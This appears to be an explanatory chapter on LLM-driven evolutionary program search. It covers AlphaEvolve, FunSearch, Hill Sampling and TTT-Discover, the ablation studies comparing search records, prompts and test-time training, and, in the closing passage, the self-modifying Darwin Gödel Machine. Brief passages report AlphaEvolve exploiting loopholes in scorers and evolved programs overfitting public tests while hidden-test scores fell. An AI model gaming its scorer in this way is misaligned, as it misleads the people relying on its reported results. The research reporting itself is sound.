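AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice brings the 4×4 case down to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The same method can multiply large matrices in blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't work on blocks.

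AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods themselves. It started with a standard search program that adjusts numbers a little at a time. The scorer ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. After 15 mutations, the program chose its starting numbers differently, added noise to escape dead ends, and penalised numbers that weren't close to whole or half numbers. Programs evolved this way beat the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix.

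In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on several. They mainly used "search mode", in which each new program receives the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. Early in a run, the successful programs make large gains from a poor start, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments. Gains accumulate within a run, and the final construction often comes from several programs run in sequence, none of which could have produced it alone.

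### AlphaEvolve without evolution

Novikov and colleagues tested whether repeated independent attempts by the model could match AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem and on kissing numbers, which are about how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They compared the full system with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. At equal shares of the computing budget, the full system did significantly better on both problems.

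Results also got worse when the team removed the background information from the prompt. On the matrix problem, they also got worse when the team used only a small model, stopped the instructions from evolving, or let only one part of the program evolve. These tests measure different things, because the background information is human knowledge and the larger model's advantage comes from its training. Only the evolved programs and instructions came from the system's own experience.

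The evidence for evolution is good but limited to two problems, with three runs of each version. The repeated sampler also had a hard task, because it had to make every improvement to a simple starting program in a single answer, while the full system could make them one at a time.

More search can partly make up for a weaker model. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem about the overlap of a function with a shifted copy of itself, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record, and the run cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

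### What happens inside a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected full records of 121 runs because the best score at the end of a run does not show how the system reached it. The records, which they call EvoTrace, cover four openly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including ShinkaEvolve, with five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations, which is short by AlphaEvolve's standards.

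The best program was typically only six generations from the starting program in a mathematics run, and only four in a contest run. Most of the other programs were dead ends. Gains accumulated over a handful of steps, though a smoothly rising chart might suggest dozens.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine types and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Most of the systems' edits were of types that were less likely to raise the score, and the most common type was changing a number, such as how long a search should run. Bringing in an outside software library multiplied the odds of an improvement by about 3.6, compared with 1.6 for making the code more efficient and 1.55 for replacing a core part of the algorithm.

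To find out how much of the progress was only tuning, the team took 15 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the numbers in them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. Each program got only 24 trials. For 13 of the 15, tuning matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one run, the task was to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution ended at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program from that run reached 0.886.

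This is a serious criticism of these systems' efficiency, but it doesn't show that they fail to learn. Bayesian optimisation also keeps a record and learns from it, and it started from programs that evolution had already improved. The finding suggests that a language model is an inefficient way to tune numbers, and that evolution mainly contributes the structure it finds earlier in a run. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

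The systems kept poor track of failed changes. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five iterations before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring an old line may be useful, since a setting that harmed one version of a program may suit a later one. But the model often has no record that a change has already failed, because the prompt includes good programs without the history of lines deleted from them. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest including that history.

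Pelleriti and colleagues also went back to 36 moments when a run had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original and typically scored 76% as high. They conclude that the prompt, and so the record it draws on, accounts for much of the gain. That may overstate the prompt's role, because the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement. A typical replay may have been no better than the program it was meant to improve. Luck seems to matter a lot at each step, and selection preserves the lucky results.

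### Why some models evolve better programs than others

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning short routes, finding equations that fit data and writing packing rules. Each run had 30 generations, usually of ten new candidates. For comparison, they took each model's best result from 12 attempts without evolution, which they call its zero-shot performance. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, for four of the models.

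| Model | Best of 12 attempts without evolution | After the first generation | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 46.5 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral-24B-Instruct | 42.8 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

A run with 300 candidates should beat 12 attempts even without evolution, so the rise from the first column to the last does not prove that evolution helped. The comparison between models is more informative. Models that did well without evolution tended to do well with it, but Mistral-24B-Instruct started behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and finished ahead of all 14 other models. One-shot ability therefore explains only part of the outcome. That finding matters more than the ranking, because all of these models are old by late 2026.

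Zhang and colleagues call the successful models local refiners. These models often made small changes that improved on the parent programs, and their candidates gradually gathered in one promising region. Weaker models kept moving to very different candidates, and their occasional big successes were followed by long periods without progress. Producing more novel candidates did not predict a better result. A statistical model based on zero-shot performance and the size of the changes explained about 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding how often a language model improved on the parent programs raised this to 37%.

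Part of that link is unavoidable, since a run with many improvements tends to end with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they replaced some of a good refiner's candidates with candidates from a model that had similar zero-shot performance but refined less well. Final scores fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on writing prompts. But Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally adding a cheaper model to a strong one sometimes helped, perhaps because it suggested different approaches. The two findings are compatible if a little variety helps a search that is otherwise good at refinement.

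### Answers to one problem and rules for many

The 512-point cap set applies to a single problem, but FunSearch also found rules that work on problems it had not seen. The clearest example is bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the packer must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Two common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a new rule on one set of packing problems. The team then tested that rule on other problems, some with many more items. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

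| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set OR1 (same size as in evolution) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard set OR4 (larger) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Scheduling-like, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Scheduling-like, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules put an item in the fullest bin only if it fits very tightly. Otherwise they usually choose a bin with more room, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fill. This strategy applies to packing in general, so finding it counts as transfer, and as learning by Mitchell's definition if the task is packing bins.

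AlphaEvolve evolved a similar rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a packing problem in which each job needs both processing power and memory. The rule is a few lines long and was evolved on past workloads, but it also beat the existing rule on recent workloads held back for testing. Google now uses it in all its data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of its computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Another evolved rule divides large matrix multiplications into blocks for the chips that train Gemini. The team evolved it on half of the matrix shapes that engineers used and kept the other half for testing. The rule made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

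In mathematics, an evolved rule can come with a proof that it always works. Georgiev and colleagues used a second mode, which they call generalizer mode, to look for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids whose side is a prime number $p$. The scorer tested each program on many primes, which favoured constructions that worked for all of them. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found one of size at most

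$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check. AlphaEvolve also generalised better when the team showed it earlier solutions only for small cases, perhaps because it then had to find a simple idea.

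Evolved programs can also fail to transfer, because evolution can fit the scorer rather than the problem. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems: their public scores rose while their hidden scores fell. On one problem, two systems improved on the public tests, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

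By 2026, companies were using many such rules and programs. In May, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported 30% fewer errors in a system that detects genetic variants, quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error, and 20% less unnecessary writing of data in Google's Spanner database. AlphaEvolve had also become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In July, Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026) announced its release to all Google Cloud customers. These results show that what the loop finds is useful outside it, but we can't tell from them how much the record contributed, because they are compared with earlier methods and not with independent attempts.

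### What reaches the next run

The bin-packing rule does not help FunSearch find cap sets, and by default very little passes from one run to another. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, part of the manual for AlphaEvolve, explains that the system works from the code and background information the user provides. The best program from an old run enters a new one only if a user puts it there. Some newer systems carry more over. *TurboEvolve* (2026) starts new islands from programs that earlier runs have scored, and *EvoMem* (2026) extracts reusable knowledge from past runs. In a route-planning test in *AlgoEvo* (2026), runs that started from an algorithm discovered earlier found routes about 3% shorter than runs that started from scratch.

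People do much of the learning between AlphaEvolve runs. Georgiev and colleagues got better at writing prompts the more they used the system, and they had to repair scorers after AlphaEvolve found loopholes in them. Experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months working out the goals, constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. Customers of Google Cloud's version still have to supply the scorer, according to *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

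A single sentence in the prompt can greatly improve the results. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, in a two-dimensional grid of $q^2$ points. Without hints, it could leave out only about $q \log q$ of the points. When they told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, it immediately found sets that left out roughly that many and eventually matched the figure. The hint came from published mathematics. A system that could record such facts itself and retrieve them for related problems could accumulate gains across runs as well as within them.

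AlphaEvolve's results can also affect the training of later models, though more slowly. Gemini's training now uses the faster matrix operation, so Google can train later models in slightly less time, and those models can then propose changes in later versions of AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months. The faster operation doesn't teach the new model what AlphaEvolve found, so they suggest a more direct method: training the next models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. With either method, the weights change in ordinary training outside the loop, and the models stay fixed during each run of AlphaEvolve.

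## The same mathematical problems with parts of the loop removed or added

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with repeated sampling on only two problems. Several other groups have since run their own systems on problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Some removed parts of the loop, and others trained the model while it searched. Their problems and scorers are nearly the same, so together the studies come close to a controlled experiment on what each part contributes.

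Two of the problems appear in most of the papers. One is circle packing, in which the goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.63586.

Erdős' minimum-overlap problem dates from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two groups of equal size, $A$ and $B$, so that when you subtract every number in $B$ from every number in $A$, the most common result occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four different results once each, so it is better. As $n$ grows, the lowest achievable count of the most common result, divided by $n$, approaches a constant. Mathematicians knew it lay between 0.379005 and 0.380927 when AlphaEvolve lowered the upper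 limit to 0.380924. A program lowers the limit further by constructing a function that describes how densely $A$ fills each part of the range.

### When a record saves attempts

Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of making any particular one. A single attempt makes all three with probability $1/100^3$, so repeated sampling needs about 1,000,000 attempts on average. A system that keeps each improvement and then works on the next needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. For $m$ improvements that each have probability $p$, repeated sampling needs about $1/p^m$ attempts on average, while a system that keeps each improvement needs about $m/p$.

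This calculation assumes that the improvements are independent and come in a fixed order, and that later attempts don't undo earlier ones. If the improvements can come in any order, the total falls to about 184. The most important assumption is that each improvement raises the score by itself. If the score rises only when all three are present, as with the parity functions that natural selection can't learn, the system has no partial progress to keep and the advantage disappears.

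The advantage also shrinks as the model gets better. If each improvement has a 1 in 2 chance, repeated sampling needs 8 attempts and the system with a record needs 6.

Circle packing may be closer to this easy case than it looks. The model writes a program that can spend minutes moving circles and keeping every change that helps, so an ordinary optimisation routine makes most of the small improvements within a single attempt. The model only has to choose a good routine and starting arrangement.

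### Simple methods on a $20 budget

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

Independent sampling drew up to 2,000 programs from the model and kept the best. Sequential conditioned sampling produced 20 programs at a time and then showed the model three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. It picked these three at random from the programs that had run successfully, so it kept a record but did not select by score beyond dropping failures. After ten batches it discarded the record and started again.

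The third method was ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI designed to find good programs with few samples. It divides its programs into separate populations, chooses parents for score and diversity, and rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones. The table gives the results on six of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Record without selection by score |
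|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

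Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied with it on two. The method that kept a record but did not select by score beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied with it on two. Compared with independent sampling, keeping the record gave a better result on four problems, the same result on three and a worse one on two. This benefit is modest, and the differences are small enough that luck could account for some of them.

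The results are generally close, but the kissing number is an exception. Mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve reached 593, but none of the three $20 methods got past 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to write down the spheres' positions directly instead of extending a known construction. This was also one of the two problems on which Novikov and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve beats repeated sampling, so they may have tested a problem that favours step-by-step improvement. Keeping a record wasn't enough by itself at this budget, though, since ShinkaEvolve kept the most elaborate one and did worst. AlphaEvolve probably had much more money and expert advice.

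Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, but they adjusted its settings to improve its results. They also had no obvious reason to make it look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern.

They also found that the prompt can matter as much as the method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints about circle packing, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made the two simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written the hints to correct that system's typical mistakes. Many earlier comparisons gave each system its own prompt, so some of the differences they reported may come from the prompts.

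The record seems to matter more when it is hard to get a program to run at all. On ten machine-learning competitions, the simple method with a record matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE six times, while independent sampling did so twice. First drafts almost never ran, because the instructions left out details of the data. Both simple methods therefore needed an extra step that gave the model the error and had it repair the program.

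Selection can also do harm when the scorer is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design procedures for answering questions from a mathematics exam, and scored each procedure on 30 questions, asking each one three times. The winning procedures lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's exam, while a simple majority vote over several answers lost about 5%. The systems had partly selected procedures that had scored well by luck. Scorers for circle packing and the other mathematical problems are close to exact, so this error hardly arises there.

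### A gain that search could not make

The largest improvement in the study came from a person. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) can both stop taking negative values. Programs search for a few coefficients that define a function with the lowest possible score. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three $20 methods also reached 0.3521.

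Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem by hand so that programs could use more coefficients and calculate with them more reliably. With this new formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This is an improvement of 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement that search had achieved with the old formulation.

None of the systems could have found this, because the formulation is part of the scorer and they can't edit the scorer. They are like Shalizi's Bayesian, who can move towards the best hypothesis on the list but can't add one. A shared limit also makes methods look more alike than they are, since even a much better search would have stopped at 0.3521.

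### A record of one program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, reduced the record to a single program. In round $t$, their system shows a frozen model the best program so far, $x_t$, and draws $N$ edited versions of it, usually 512. It runs them all, takes the one with the highest score, $y_t$, and applies this rule:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } r(y_t) \ge r(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

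Here $r$ is the score each program received when the system ran it. If the scores tie, the new program replaces the old one, which lets the search drift among equally good programs, much like the neutral mutations in Valiant's model. The system keeps only one program at a time and does not try to combine or diversify programs.

Beck and colleagues at Oracle tried this on three problems, using a different open model for each. Higher scores are better for circle packing and sets.

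| Problem | Frozen model | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | gpt-oss-20b | 2.6359830849 | 2.6358627564 | 2.6359830774 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.380898 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Sums and differences of sets | OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 |

The circle-packing run set a new published record after 14 rounds, which took under five hours on eight GPUs. It beat the old record by less than a hundred-millionth, so the best methods have probably all reached about the same ceiling on this problem, which makes it a poor test for ranking them.

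The fairer comparison is with repeated sampling, which used the same model and the same number of attempts but always edited the original program. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. On Erdős' problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best.

The record made no clear difference on the sets problem, where the task is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. Every run's starting program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. Keeping the best edit of this misleading program didn't help the system escape from it. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues used another model, removed the starting program and mentioned in the prompt what the known solutions look like. That run reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

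They also tried adding many of the parts from more elaborate systems on Erdős' problem. These included keeping several good programs, adding random or unusually different ones, evolving separate populations, and showing the model the output from running its program. None brought a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. It is surprising that showing the output didn't help, given how useful error messages were in the machine-learning competitions. A program that runs properly but scores slightly too low may produce little output that would help the model improve it.

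A larger record can still help in longer runs. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared databases holding 70, 1,000 and 10,000 programs, using a small frozen model. Runs with the smallest database improved fastest at first because they used their best programs more often, but they soon stalled. After about 20,000 attempts, runs with the larger databases did better because they had more varied programs to build on. Most of the Hill Sampling runs were shorter than that. Beck and colleagues also cite a July 2026 comparison of many such systems by Gupta and colleagues, which found that no single design was best everywhere.

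### How much information comes from the scorer

Hill Sampling is simple enough that we can calculate a limit on how much the system learns from its scorer. The scores affect later rounds only by determining which program the model sees next. With 512 candidates and the option of keeping the old program, each round has 513 possible outcomes. Choosing among them conveys at most

$$\log_2 513 \approx 9.003 \text{ bits}$$

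and 14 rounds convey at most $14 \times 9.003$, or about 126 bits. That is less than it takes to store 16 characters of ordinary text.

The winning circle packing consists of 78 numbers, which take about 5,000 bits to store, and the program that produced it is several thousand characters long. So the scorer's choices can't have specified either. The model wrote the program using knowledge of optimisation from its training, and the program calculated the positions.

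But 126 bits can change the odds enormously. If each of the 14 rounds found an improvement that only one edit in 512 would make, the odds would multiply, as they did for the three improvements, and a single draw would have a chance of 1 in $512^{14}$, or about 1 in $10^{38}$, of producing the result. Repeated sampling with the same 7,168 programs chooses only once, after the model has written them all. That choice conveys at most about 12.8 bits and comes too late to affect any of the programs.

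These figures are upper limits, and most rounds probably pass on fewer useful bits. Hill Sampling with 64 edits per round can pass on up to about 1,200 bits over 200 rounds. The 512-edit version set the record, although it can pass on at most 225 bits in the same number of attempts.

Training can extract more information, because it can use every score in a round, while Hill Sampling uses only the identity of the winner.

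### Higher averages and lower maximums

Beck and colleagues tested one such method, called evolution strategies. In each round, they made 64 versions of the model by adding small random changes to all its weights. They scored the programs each version wrote and moved the weights towards the changes that scored well.

On circle packing, this training raised the average score but lowered the best one. Among the learning rates, zero gave the highest best score, and that setting keeps the random changes but never updates the model. Ordinary repeated sampling from the unchanged model did better, and Hill Sampling did best. Combining Hill Sampling with evolution strategies did not improve results on Erdős' problem.

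A method can easily raise the average while lowering the maximum. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of scoring 100 on each attempt and otherwise score 10, for an average of 10.9. Training might turn it into a model that always scores 20. That nearly doubles the average, but the old model had a 99% chance of scoring 100 at least once in 512 attempts, and the new one has no chance of doing so. The new model might be better for a chatbot, but it is worse for setting a mathematical record, where only the best attempt counts.

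Declining variety was not the whole explanation. Beck and colleagues prevented it in some runs by raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, but the best scores didn't improve. Rewarding each version of the model for the best of eight programs didn't help either. Still, evolution strategies are only one way to train a model, and making random changes to billions of weights is a crude way to find out which changes would help.

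### Training that aims for the best attempt

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare a frozen model in a system like AlphaEvolve to a student who can never internalise the ideas behind an assignment. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on its own attempts at a problem while it works on that problem, specifically to produce one outstanding solution. The training uses low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added weights. A run consists of 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about $500.

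TTT-Discover gives each attempt with score $R$ a training weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. If $\beta$ is 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 1. A large $\beta$ focuses training almost entirely on the best attempts, while a small one brings it closer to ordinary training for a high average score. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it runs. It also keeps a record of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from good ones, with a bonus for those it has seldom used.

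Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. Each version made the same number of attempts to speed up a GPU program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The table gives the runtime, in microseconds, of the best program from each run.

| | No record | With record |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for a high average | 5,329 | 1,986 |
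| Training for the best attempt | 5,274 | 1,203 |

These runs are the clearest available evidence on how the record and the weights contribute. Adding a record to the frozen model cut the runtime by 61%, while training without a record cut it by less than 2%. With a record, training for the best attempt cut the runtime by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human program, at 1,371. Training for a high average cut it by only 4%, which fits what Beck and colleagues found with evolution strategies. These are single runs on one problem, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck alone.

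Wang and colleagues found the same thing about the record on another problem. A model that they trained, but always started from the original program, did worse than a frozen model with a growing record. They suggest that a model is so unlikely to write the final program in one step that it almost never gets a good example to learn from. With a record, it can practise on improvements it is just able to make.

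The record seems to matter more than the analogy with a student's notes suggests. The frozen model got much further with a record than the trained model did without one, although the trained model made much better use of the record.

TTT-Discover's mathematical results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of training because the paper doesn't compare any of them with results from a frozen model that has the same record. TTT-Discover lowered the upper bound in Erdős' problem to 0.380876 and improved the bound on the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.50314 to 1.50287. It matched the best known results on circle packing and fell slightly short of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality.

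Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 25,600 independent attempts with the frozen model. On Erdős' problem, these reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's result. It also beats the 0.380965 reached by OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and the same number of attempts. This comparison may understate the value of keeping a record of earlier attempts, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before it finished its answer. Even with this problem, OpenEvolve beat independent attempts on both autocorrelation inequalities.

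Training added less in biology, where most of the improvement over independent attempts came without it. The task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On two data sets not used during the search, independent attempts scored 0.62 and 0.65, OpenEvolve 0.70 and 0.71, and TTT-Discover 0.71 and 0.73.

### Training small models

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the mathematical problems. Their system, ThetaEvolve, can run the same loop with or without training, and they repeated most comparisons with three random seeds. They used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. When they trained a model, they used reinforcement learning that compares attempts made from the same starting program.

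On circle packing, training greatly helped the smaller model. Its runs averaged 2.350, compared with 2.027 for the frozen version, which reached only 2.099 even with three times as many attempts. Training made almost no difference to the larger model, which reached 2.63598 with training and 2.63595 without it, though the frozen version had about 50% more attempts.

Gains on the other problems were mostly moderate. In one case, extra attempts made up for the lack of training. The task was to fill a 29×29 grid with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. With three times the attempts, the small frozen model averaged slightly more than the trained one, 0.492 to 0.481, although the trained model had the best single run.

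Wang and colleagues also tested what the small model had learned by freezing its weights after a run on circle packing and using them in new runs. On circle packing, the new runs improved faster than runs with the original weights. Average results also rose on other problems, which the model hadn't trained on, often to the level of runs that trained on those problems. The model seems to have learned something general about improving programs. Systems that carry written lessons between tasks are meant to achieve this kind of transfer without changing any weights.

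A control experiment supports this interpretation. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for formatting its answers correctly, results were no better than with the frozen model. So the benefit came from the scores and not just from better formatting.

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, trained even smaller models within a loop modelled on FunSearch. Their system, EvoTune, periodically takes pairs of programs written from the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The table shows bin packing results on new test problems, averaged over ten runs of up to 22,400 programs each. Each figure is the average percentage gap between the 50 best programs and a theoretical optimum, so lower is better.

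| Model | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8 billion | 3.19 | 2.80 |
| Granite 3.1, 2 billion | 2.97 | 2.82 |

Training helped all three models, and it also helped on route planning and fitting blocks into a grid. Surina and colleagues report the same difficulty with maximums as Beck and colleagues. The average score rose in nearly every training run, but significant gains among the best programs took careful tuning. To preserve variety, they used a form of training that discourages the model from dropping any of its original kinds of answer, and they restarted from the original weights at each update.

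### Training an adviser for a frozen model

Training usually requires access to the weights, which the companies behind the strongest models seldom give outsiders. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by dividing the work between two models. A small open model proposes ideas, judges how new they are and chooses which to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stays frozen, then turns the chosen idea into code. Only the small model is trained on the results. Having Gemini write the code also makes the scores more informative for training, because a good idea is less likely to fail through a coding mistake.

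Their training method changes its aim during the run. Early on, it rewards ideas that score above the average of their group. Later, when most candidates are small variations on a good program, it increasingly rewards only those that raise the best score in a group. If $A^{\text{avg}}$ and $A^{\text{top}}$ are the two kinds of credit, on a common scale, the adviser receives

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{avg}} + \alpha\,A^{\text{top}}$$

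where $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. This is another response to the conflict between averages and maximums.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on practical problems in which scoring a candidate can take many minutes. One was to spread the work of a large AI model evenly over many chips. Training halved the number of candidates needed for this problem, but the version without training eventually reached the same level. On recommending videos to users and predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, the trained version ended with better results.

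### Models, budgets and what they hide

Across these studies, training during the search helped most when the model was small or the problem still left room for improvement. It helped little where frozen systems were already close to the best possible result, and it could make results worse when it optimized the wrong objective. The size of the benefit is hard to estimate because the studies differ in much more than whether they change the weights.

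The choice of model often matters more than training. In Surina and colleagues' bin-packing results, the frozen Granite model beat the trained Llama model. On Erdős' problem, TTT-Discover with a model of 8 billion weights reached 0.380932, worse than independent attempts by the frozen gpt-oss-120b. When Beck and colleagues switched Hill Sampling from the Mistral model to gpt-oss-20b, the result improved to 0.380882. That closed most of the gap to TTT-Discover's 0.380876, which came from training a model about six times larger.

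Budgets vary just as widely. The runs with the $20 limit produced at most about 2,000 programs per problem, TTT-Discover produced 25,600, and the longest trained runs of ThetaEvolve produced over 100,000. A method that looks wasteful at 1,000 attempts may be the best at 100,000, as the comparison of database sizes showed. Gideoni and colleagues think their results would hold at larger budgets, and they cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

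Most of the comparisons between trained and frozen versions give both the same number of attempts. This favours training because it ignores the cost of training, money that could buy the frozen version more attempts. Surina and colleagues acknowledge this extra cost and leave the trade-off for future research. Wang and colleagues came closest to addressing it. They gave their frozen models up to three times as many attempts, and the trained models still did better in most cases.

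Many users must choose between a stronger model they can't train and a weaker one they can. Results from two past programming contests, in which entrants write programs for difficult optimisation problems, suggest that the two options can score close to each other. On a scheduling problem, TTT-Discover, which trained gpt-oss-120b, scored 848.41 million, while a system that used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both frozen, scored 848.37 million. Both systems would have beaten every human entrant. On a geometry problem, the trained model scored 567,062, just above the best human and well above the 558,026 that ShinkaEvolve scored with a mix of stronger frozen models.

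## Agents that rewrite their own code

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems evolve solutions to a problem, while the scaffold that runs the search mostly stays as people wrote it. But a scaffold is also a program, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this about a change to a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent changes its own code, and a benchmark then measures how well the new version writes code.

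### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent was deliberately basic. It had a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite all of it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another frozen model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
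3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it passes that stage, 50 more. The strongest agents attempt another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive with its score.

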